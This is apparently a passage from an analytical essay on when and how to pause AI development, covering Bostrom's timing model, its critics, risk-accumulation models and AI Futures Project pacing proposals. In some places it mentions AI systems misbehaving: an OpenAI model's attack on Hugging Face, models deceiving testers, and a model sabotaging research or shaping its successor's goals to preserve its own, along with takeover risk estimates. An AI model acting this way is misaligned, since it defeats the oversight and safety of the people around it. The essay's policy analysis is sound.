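| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The starting risk matters more than any of these changes. Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it reduces the value of life after the launch, but it shortens the wait if that life is much better than life now. The aversion to risk is also mild. In the last row, people who start from a 50 per cent risk launch when the chance that everyone dies is still about 21 per cent.

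However good life after the launch might be, people should not launch while the risk exceeds (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate at which safety improves. This limit matters for the argument that AI's benefits are too large to delay. With ρ at 3 per cent and safety improving by 20 per cent a year, the limit is about 20 per cent. If the risk today were 50 per cent, waiting about four years would be justified even if life after the launch were infinitely valuable, because the wait would make people more likely to reach it.

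The same reasoning answers several readers' complaint that 1,400 years is an arbitrary number. In the basic timing model, with safety improving by 20 per cent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the risk at which people should launch only from 9.8 to 10.1 per cent. But if people could expect to live only 60 years after the launch, they should wait until the risk fell to 3.4 per cent, which would take about 12 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent.

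### Why Bostrom puts the pause late

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant speed. Bostrom therefore divides the future into two phases. In phase 1, which lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, researchers can study only weaker models and general theory, and safety improves by 5 or 10 per cent a year. In phase 2, the system exists but its developers hold it back while researchers test it, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this phase, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

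The next table follows one of his scenarios, in which the system is available immediately and the risk starts at 50 per cent.

| Stage of phase 2 | Length | Annual rate at which risk falls | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

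With discounting and risk aversion included, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which covers the two fast stages and ends when progress slows. It is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 per cent and 6.3 years if the risk is 80 per cent. In most of the eight scenarios, the best pause is between a few months and a few years.

Bostrom also asks what happens if developers can shorten phase 1, and finds that they often should. Suppose phase 1 would normally last five years, with safety improving by 5 per cent a year, and the starting risk is 50 per cent. The best plan is to skip those five years, get the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which is still 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the starting risk in the same scenario is 80 per cent, developers should take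 the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

The advice to hurry first and pause later depends on the rates in the table, which Bostrom chose to illustrate a pattern and did not estimate from data. In his model, the only downside of hurrying through phase 1 is losing the safety work that people would have done in that time. The model also assumes that disaster can happen only at launch, so the system is harmless while researchers study it. But the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face was not on sale at the time. If a system is dangerous enough to need a pause, its developers must be able to contain it during the pause, and someone who doubts that they can should prefer to stop earlier.

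A late pause also needs someone able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is one where the leading developer gives up some of its lead, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift development to less careful developers, or let chips and algorithms accumulate, allowing a sudden jump afterwards. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to stop when it mattered.

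Conditions outside the laboratory can also change the best launch date. If AI that falls just short of superintelligence made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to build bioweapons, waiting would be more dangerous too. In the scenario above, but with a starting risk of 20 per cent, doubling the death rate during phase 2 shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. Better medicine has the opposite effect. If doctors became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, most people alive could expect to see a launch 50 years from now, and Bostrom thinks waiting that long might then make sense.

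Readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, even though that likelihood could change his answer more than almost any other factor. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make the best wait longer, but said it has been slow so far. He added that weaker AI might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. Treatments that need no new model therefore strengthen the case for a pause in two ways, because a halt doesn't delay them and each one makes waiting less harmful.

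### A plan that depends on test results

In the last version, unlike the earlier ones, people don't know how large the risk is. Bostrom supposes that the system's initial risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk will probably fail, while one with a 10 per cent risk will usually pass.

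The seven values average 50 per cent, and the first cut of a fifth lowers that average to 40 per cent before the first test. If the system passes, the estimate falls to about 24 per cent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to about 64 per cent. A single result changes the estimate a lot, but the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

The best plan in this situation is to decide whether to launch or keep working based on the test results so far, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Compared with the best fixed date, testing sometimes lengthens the wait and sometimes shortens it. In a scenario with five years of phase 1 and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, where the system is available at once, testing shortens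 the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk at launch rises slightly, but people still gain because they no longer spend years waiting for a system that tests have already shown to be fairly safe.

The gains are small, at most 3.6 per cent in expected utility, partly because Bostrom assumed weak and infrequent tests, by his own account. They could be even smaller in practice, because a dangerous system that behaved well when it recognised a test would pass more often than in the model. Test results also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them, and a company with a product to sell may not be. *Forms a staged pause can take* describes proposals that tie the end of a pause to such results.

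### People who do not exist yet

The most common objection to the paper is that it counts only people now alive. If everyone dies, later generations will never exist, and the model leaves out this loss. One reader argued that public decisions should not be based on a view that is indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive gets a good life first. The reader added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

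Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He also said that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as cases where governments plan for people not yet born. Evidence on public opinion is mixed. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

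Even a small concern for later generations changes the results. One reader of Bostrom's post rebuilt the basic timing model and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is eight months, which gives them about 1,120 more years of expected life. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years. By then the risk of extinction has fallen to about 6 per cent, compared with almost 19 per cent after eight months. They can wait so much longer because life expectancy changes slowly around the best date.

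Counting future generations favours delay only if the delay lowers the total risk of extinction. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, because we would lose the whole future to extinction but only a small part of it to a delay. According to Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could make long-run survival more likely by shortening the dangerous period, even though it raised the risk in the meantime.

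### The certain death of 97 per cent

Bostrom writes in a footnote to his paper that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader illustrated what this implies with a deal that would give 3 per cent of people 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97 per cent today. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now and the same as if everyone together took a 97 per cent risk of death for 1,400 more years. Nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous. But for anyone who cares even a little about the future, the shared gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while the 3 per cent who survive the killing could rebuild.

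Bostrom replied that he never meant a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, only that launching at a lower risk increases life expectancy under the model's assumptions. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the expected results are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are fair points about the killing, but they do not make a launch that risks everyone's life any better. The comparison shows that a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. This also applies to the more detailed versions of the model, in which the best launch date can leave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that everyone dies.

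### Who agrees to the operation

Consent is central to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's criticism in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of those who bear it. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. He calls Bostrom's silence on the subject shockingly elitist.

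Bostrom told a reader with a similar complaint that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. One can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, but the comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. The heart patient risks only his own life and can refuse, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, including healthy 20-year-olds who would gain by waiting and people who do not want to live for 1,400 years.

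Häggström also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, though he offers no survey. Bostrom considers the wish to see relatives live and be happy, but he thinks grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren roughly cancel out the young who want to save their grandparents. This comparison leaves out people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

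Häggström's remaining charge is that Bostrom argues for acceleration but can deny it by saying that he only followed one view to its conclusions. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also writes, without that qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical upshot. He conceded to another critic that people may well quote the paper loosely.

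The model favours acceleration more in some versions than in others. Häggström points out that it sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk, but in the basic timing table this happens only when safety work makes no progress. If safety work progresses by 20 per cent a year, it is best to wait ten years at the same risk. Häggström's description fits the two-phase version better, where hurrying towards the system is often the best plan.

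The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but some readers feared worse, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including such outcomes would lower the maximum risk at which anyone should launch, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely they are.

### The models of Binder and Jones

People had modelled the trade-off before Bostrom, mostly with future generations in mind. In Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, the only aim is for humanity to survive and end up with a safe superintelligence, so the only drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when waiting longer would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as it would lower the chance of surviving until launch.

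Binder's model uses almost the same mathematics as Bostrom's, but with a far smaller hazard from waiting. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that safety work removes 20 per cent of AI risk annually. The launch should then wait until the risk falls to about 0.45 per cent, which takes 21 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. Bostrom's formula recommends launching at 9.8 per cent, after 7.3 years, because it counts every individual death during the wait. Much of the dispute over how long to pause is therefore about whether the 170,000 people who die each day should be counted in the same calculation as the survival of humanity. Binder's model also shows why a race is dangerous. A government that fears defeat in war will use its own chance of destruction, which is higher than humanity's, and so will launch at a risk that is too high for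 everyone else.

By Bostrom's account, the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, the planner should stop early. If AI also makes people live longer, the planner should accept much more risk, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra income does.

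The danger in Jones's model is a state risk, whereas the danger in Bostrom's is a step risk. A state risk of 1 per cent a year, for instance, adds up to about 33 per cent over 40 years, even though each year's risk may look worth taking.

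## Whether many justified steps add up to a justified course

In Jones's model, a planner who looked only one year ahead could keep a dangerous AI running for forty years without ever weighing the total risk. People who defend AI progress by justifying each new model separately can make the same mistake. Whether they do depends on which drawbacks and benefits they count at each step.

### When the steps do add up

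Let Vₖ be the value that people can expect, judged from the start, if they take k steps and then stop. The value of taking all n steps is the sum of what each one adds:

Vₙ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁)

If no step makes things worse, the whole course cannot make things worse either. So step-by-step reasoning is valid, provided that people count every downside of each step, including its own risk, any later choices it closes off, and whatever they would have gained by waiting before they took it. They must also count only the benefits that the step itself adds.

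Early steps often have negative value when each is judged on its own benefits and risks. If nearly all the benefit comes with superintelligence, the next model adds risk but little benefit. It is then worth building only if the course is worth finishing, so its defenders have to argue for the whole course.

### One prize, counted twelve times

Bostrom's timing model assumes a single launch that brings the whole benefit at once. He notes that in reality there may instead be a series of advances and deployments, and he expects his reasoning to carry over. It does so only if the full benefit of the launch is not counted again for each advance.

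Suppose superintelligence is twelve models away, each model takes two months to build, and the last one would prevent all 62 million deaths a year. Someone who counts every death that superintelligence would ever prevent as a benefit of building the next model, and does the same for each later model, counts the same benefit twelve times. If the alternative is to build the next model two months later, building it now brings superintelligence forward by two months, which would save at most about 10 million lives.

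This is still an enormous number, but a 3 per cent risk of killing everyone means about 250 million deaths on average. The two-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than an eighth of a percentage point, from 3 per cent to just under 2.9. If the delay would not change the risk, developers who are going to build the model anyway should build it now.

### Small risks in a row

If each of twelve steps carries a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all twelve is 0.97¹², or about 69 per cent, so the combined risk is about 31 per cent. Even at 1 per cent per step, the combined risk is about 11 per cent. A large enough benefit might justify a 31 per cent risk, but a developer who approves each step separately never has to decide whether it does.

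Starting and then reconsidering is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose people would accept a risk of at most 20 per cent to get superintelligence. With twelve steps ahead of them, the total risk is above that limit, so they should refuse to start. But if they take five steps anyway and survive, the remaining seven carry a total risk of only 19 per cent, so they should now go on, even though taking the first five was a mistake.

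A regulator can also overlook how risk accumulates from month to month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers an AI company during takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything. In Gan's main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and a regulator allows up to 12 months of delay while capping the hazard of catastrophe at 4.9 per cent a month. A company that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would obey the rule and still run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe. A schedule that Gan designs to respect the cap reduces the total risk to 8 per cent or less, because it stays below the cap most of the time.

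### Why a safe record is weak evidence

Building twelve models without disaster does little to show that the thirteenth will be safe, even if every model carries the same risk. If that risk were 22 per cent, a developer would still build twelve safe models in a row about one time in twenty.

Later models are also likely to be more dangerous, because a more capable system is better able to escape control and can do more harm if it does. Gan takes an overall risk of 75 per cent at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability gained during the takeoff period. If the whole gain comes in ten equal steps, the first carries a risk of about 4 per cent and the last about 26. Someone who judged the last step by the average of the first five would expect about 7 per cent. Nobody has measured how steeply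 danger rises, but if it rises at all, estimates based on earlier steps will be too low for later ones.

### Steps that narrow later choices

Suppose a new model would do 10 units of good on its own, but its successor would do 30 units of net harm. If people can still refuse the successor after building the first model, they should build the first. But if building the first creates an even chance that they can no longer refuse the second, the first model's expected value falls to minus 5, and they should refuse both.

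This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control. A company that borrows to build data centres needs a better product to repay its lenders. Customers who reorganise their work around AI come to depend on it, and rivals who see a model succeed start building their own. *Why governments and companies find it hard to stop* covers how strong these pressures are. Anyone who judges a step as if the next choice will be just as free is ignoring these pressures.

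### One more month of safety work

Supporters of a pause can make the same errors in reverse. Another month of safety work always lowers the risk a little, so they can always ask for one more. If they credit each month with preventing the whole catastrophe, they too count the same benefit many times. Small delays also add up to a long one, during which people die whose deaths superintelligence might have prevented.

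Another month of pause brings less benefit as the risk falls, and Bostrom's formula gives a level of risk at which people should stop waiting. A pause can also create dependence, since officials who run it and firms that profit from it may want it to continue.

### How speed affects each kind of risk

Going slower spreads the same steps over more months. This adds state risk but leaves step risk unchanged unless developers use the extra time for safety work. The table assumes twelve steps and a state risk of 0.2 per cent a month.

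| Pace | Time taken | Risk of each step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month per step | 12 months | 3% | 32.3% |
| Two months per step, no gain in safety | 24 months | 3% | 33.9% |
| Two months per step, extra month halves the step risk | 24 months | 1.5% | 20.5% |

In this example, the slower pace does not raise the total risk if the extra month lowers the risk of each step from 3 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. If the state risk were higher, safety work would have to lower the risk of each step further.

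Gan proves a general version of the middle row. If safety research achieves nothing and existing models carry some state risk, then lowering the fixed share of compute that a company may use to develop better models raises the total risk. In the main scenario, cutting that share from 50 to 7.7 per cent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30 and raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that puts more of the delay near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous, raises the risk by 16.8 points.

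A pause at the very start is an exception. It lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if the safety research is useless, because chips keep accumulating during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. Gan assumes that this speed is not itself dangerous. *How much safety a pause buys while computing power grows* examines that assumption.

### Whether faster growth is safer

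*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the state-risk argument to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI's risks. But if each step carries its own 3 per cent risk, the ten steps together carry a 26 per cent risk at either speed.

The article draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, who are more careful. In their first model, the hazard of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk is the hazard at each level, δ(A), multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

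X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Doubling the speed through any range of technology levels halves the risk in that range. Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk if technology eventually becomes safe enough, and does no harm in the long run if it never does, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed. Stopping forever at a level that is even slightly dangerous also makes catastrophe certain.

That last result applies to a permanent halt in all technology. A temporary pause adds only the risk of the time it lasts, which may be small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent a year, and jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent. At that hazard, a one-year pause that lowered the step risk of AI by half a percentage point would easily be worthwhile. *How Do AI Timelines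 Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut AI risk by about 1 per cent and add only 0.0001 per cent of natural risk. It finds that the reduction in AI risk still exceeds the added risk when nuclear war and climate change are included, but it omits engineered pandemics from that comparison, which may be a larger danger.

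The model also assumes that all technologies speed up together, whereas a pause on frontier models would let work on vaccines and other protections continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace that does not depend on other technology, and speeding up the dangerous technology alone can cut the chance of long-term survival to zero. Laws and public institutions may well be like these safety measures, since better AI does not necessarily make a parliament act sooner.

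Their second model builds on Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument about the "time of perils" and adds a government that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls as richer people spend more on protection, so faster growth brings the safer period forward. This holds only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and the government balances consumption against safety as well as it can. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse this result, and say the result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

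The effect of faster progress on total step risk depends on how much it raises the hazard, or risk per unit of time. Leaving policy aside, if doubling the pace doubles the hazard, the total risk stays the same, because the danger is twice as high for half as long. Going faster is safer if the hazard less than doubles, and more dangerous if it more than doubles. The hazard could plausibly more than double for AI if models arrive faster than people can find their faults. Good policy makes it more likely that speed lowers the risk, but does not guarantee it. Stopping before a dangerous step avoids that step's risk altogether.

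Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a newer version that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The same version still includes the reservation about step risk, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). 2PM, a business newsletter, nevertheless tells executives to outrun danger instead of slowing down, advice that follows only where state risk dominates.

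One commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that speeding through the dangerous period stops making sense if the peak risk is high enough. In the first model, speed helps no matter how high the peak is, as long as people will go through it anyway. But someone who cares mainly about the next forty years may prefer to stay at today's low level of risk, even though staying there forever would eventually lead to disaster.

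### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use an economic model to study what to do when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. They distinguish learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which evidence arrives over time. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, so holding back preserves the option of never going further.

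Suppose a new model has a 60 per cent chance of being good, worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth minus 12. Building it now is worth 1.2 on average, which is better than never building it. But if waiting a year would reveal which it is, and would reduce the benefit of a good model to 9, a bad model could be avoided. Waiting is then worth 5.4 on average, so building now looks justified only when waiting is left out of the comparison.

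In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides how far to scale a technology that is either good or bad for society. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to take risks, perhaps because others bear part of the harm. The regulator caps how far the company may scale the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap. A cap at the present level amounts to a pause.

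Their first theorem is that the right cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately learns and however much it likes risk. The regulator finds this cap by working out, from public evidence alone, how fast to scale the technology. The cap stops the company from going faster. A company that chooses to go slower probably knows something bad, and since it likes risk more than society does, society gains from its caution too. The second theorem is that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only such rule that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. That would help with the problem of steps that narrow later choices, although a regulator may still give in to political pressure, which the model leaves out.

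Neither theorem supports a particular speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. Their model also runs for a fixed number of periods, and no catastrophe can end it early. They allow for a technology that becomes safer while people wait, for example through safety research, and find that a suitably adjusted speed limit is still best.

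### Learning from weaker systems

The best defence of small steps is that people learn from weak systems before strong ones arrive. Altman gives this reason for releasing less powerful models first. Waiting cannot entirely replace this learning by doing, because some faults appear only when people build and use a system.

If this defence is right, each step makes the next one safer. If the first of twelve steps carries a 3 per cent risk and each step teaches developers enough to cut the next one's risk by a fifth, the total risk is about 13 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if every step carried a 3 per cent risk. But if growing capability outweighs these lessons and the risk rises by a fifth at each step, the total is about 72 per cent. So the defence works only if developers learn to reduce the risk faster than growing capability increases it.

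The incremental argument also depends on mistakes being ones that people survive and notice, as they did with the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. But lessons from a weak model help only if a stronger one fails in similar ways. For example, people can learn little about a model that is able to deceive its testers by studying one that isn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and people had learned a great deal from building them. This is a fair point about the models of those three years, and it supports learning by doing. It is weaker as a forecast, because if danger rises with capability, the safety of past models is limited evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

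Learning takes time as well as experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, and that new evidence can change what earlier results meant. If a company builds the next model before it understands the last one, it loses the main benefit of small steps, which is learning from each one. This risk grows as AI takes over AI research and the time between models shrinks. Someone who defends small steps because people learn from them should want enough time between models to learn, and a way to stop the next one if the results are bad.

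## Forms a staged pause can take

Anyone who wants more time between models needs a rule for when to move on to the next one. Much of the debate has lacked such rules. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. As a result, he expected opponents to attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters to promise benefits that would never arrive.

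AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is one of the more detailed sets of rules. The group wrote it in about a week in August 2026, just after the July statement by AI company employees. It gives the US government four options, ordered from easiest to hardest to carry out. Officials would begin with a short stop, then let training resume under a limit on either the compute that companies use for AI research or the models they use for it. The final stage would be a limit on the risk of catastrophe itself.

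### A short stop

In the opening stage, companies may not improve their frontier models, including unreleased ones. The simplest way to enforce this is to let companies use their chips only to serve outside customers and require the rest to stand idle, so that training a frontier model would break the rule. Auditors with access to a company's systems would check how it uses its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

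Users would keep every existing model, and companies would keep their revenue. But a company could get its customers to do its research. An outside firm might buy access to a model, use it to produce training data, select the best of that data and sell it back to the company. The company could also save its customers' conversations and train on them once the stop ended. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers. Companies could still stockpile data for later use, and engineers could still make inference more efficient.

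The rule is easy to check because it allows so little, but this strictness is also its main drawback. Developers would have no compute for their own safety research, although most supporters of a pause expect the time to be used for such research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow it, but auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. Read literally, the rule would also stop Google DeepMind from training a successor to AlphaFold, which Hendrycks's version of a pause would allow. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the full stop as a stopgap and says it may be best to skip it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

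### Rationing compute

Companies could train again in the next stage, but with much less compute. They would have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

A company can call almost anything safety research, and much real safety research also makes models more capable. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from the compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

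Requiring publication could also weaken safety research. Researchers learn most by experimenting on the code and methods behind a company's latest models, which no company wants to reveal. If the rule is too strict, safety teams will study older or simpler systems whose faults may differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough to do little damage if companies used it all for capabilities. Outside auditors would decide which details a company could withhold, and the share would rise to 25 per cent once the arrangement worked. Even then, the group assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute, so capability research would in effect get 10 per cent.

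Two members of the group replaced this scheme with a simpler one in November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a single cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, for example 15 per cent. The company may use the rest to serve customers, do safety research or do anything else that does little to make general models more capable. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts towards the cap. This version restricts narrow scientific models less, because the compute a company uses to train a protein model, for instance, would probably not count towards the cap.

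For verification, the company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, publishes the totals, and lets an outside auditor check them. In the fuller version on their website, Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects picked at random from those the company says are not capability research.

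Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic method. It might rent chips and leave them out of its log, or record capability research under another heading. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of the company's compute, a company capped at 15 per cent could be spending 21 per cent on capability research. This would weaken the cap a good deal, but it would still hold capability research well below the 64 per cent of compute it takes in their illustration of a company with no cap.

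In the same illustration, customers get only 19 per cent. The August proposal would raise that to 70 per cent, nearly four times as much. If customers did not want that much at current prices, the company would have to charge less or find new uses for its models. Rationing could therefore bring some benefits of AI to more people sooner, while delaying those that need a better model.

The effect on users depends on where the compute for safety comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources. Taking compute from customers keeps future models on schedule but gives people less use of existing ones, while taking it from capability research delays future models. The August proposal protects customers' compute, so its downside is almost entirely delay.

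### Keeping new models out of AI research

Instead of rationing compute, the government could let companies use it as they like but restrict which models may help with AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could then sell a new model to the public immediately, while its own researchers kept using an older one.

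The rule's effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability, on some measure, doubles every 18 months, a model nine months old is about 71 per cent as capable as the newest, and researchers lose little by using it. If capability doubles every three months, the old model is only an eighth as capable, and the rule slows research severely. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept the rule because they expect it to slow research very little.

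A model trying to preserve its own goals could sabotage the research it was helping with, or train its successor to share those goals. The rule's nine-month wait gives people time to find out what a model is like before researchers at the company use it. Because the public gets each model first, outsiders also see what AI can do earlier than they otherwise would.

Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to speed up some code may be improving a product or helping to train the next model. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. The nine-month rule would have little effect if a company could retrain an old model on fresh data and keep its original date, so the clock would have to restart whenever a model changed significantly.

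The AI Futures Project recommends either this rule or the minimum shares. In the later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that a compute cap is about as good as such a lag or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag does more in the long run. They think the two are close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

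### A limit on the risk itself

Compute and the age of models matter only because they affect risk, so the last of the four options limits risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that a company's operations will cause a catastrophe in a given period. Officials would take a weighted average, with the same weights for every company, and each company's average would have to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month.

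A company would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its systems keep risk below a stated level. A company with a strong case could move quickly, while one with a weak case would have to slow down or change its methods. It might withdraw a misbehaving model, pay for closer monitoring, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. Under a compute cap, none of these steps would let it move faster. A cap also adds most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas the AI Futures Project most wants to slow the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

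In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system but said it would be hard to carry out well. Companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could punish a company it disliked by questioning its safety case. A compute cap is harder to abuse in this way because it is the same for everyone and violations are easier to prove.

By November the AI Futures Project had published an argument against relying on such a system yet. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to let companies continue. He thinks they would probably approve dangerous development.

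Westover's further objection would hold even if the assessors could predict perfectly whether a model would do harm. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. A company that never deploys a dangerous model may still discover how to build one, and a thief or a foreign government may steal the method. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later. A rule that penalises bad behaviour might discourage companies from running the tests most likely to reveal it.

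This criticism applies most strongly to a system that blocks only dangerous deployments. The August version covers a company's whole operation, so assessors could count the risk of theft, although the AI Futures Project admits that such effects are hard to include. The lack of a reliable method for estimating risk is a more serious problem, because a risk limit adds nothing if the estimates are too low.

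### Where 1 per cent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project offers the figure as an example, supposing that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With the risk limit in force, the United States could reduce that chance to around 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China. According to the post, if three companies share the remaining risk, each may run an average of roughly 1 per cent a month.

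The calculation is easy to reconstruct. If n companies each run an independent risk h every month for T months, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

R = 1 − (1 − h)^(nT)

If h is 1 per cent, R for three companies over 18 months is about 42 per cent, close to the target. At full speed, an R of 75 per cent implies a monthly risk of about 2.5 per cent for each company, so the limit would cut that monthly risk by three fifths.

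But 18 months is how long takeoff lasts when nobody slows down. The limit is partly meant to make it last longer, and the same post estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. If takeoff lasts 30 months, the total risk from three companies at 1 per cent a month each rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The table shows how much the answer depends on this and other assumptions.

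| Assumption | Total risk at 1% a month each | Monthly limit that gives 40% in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 companies, 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
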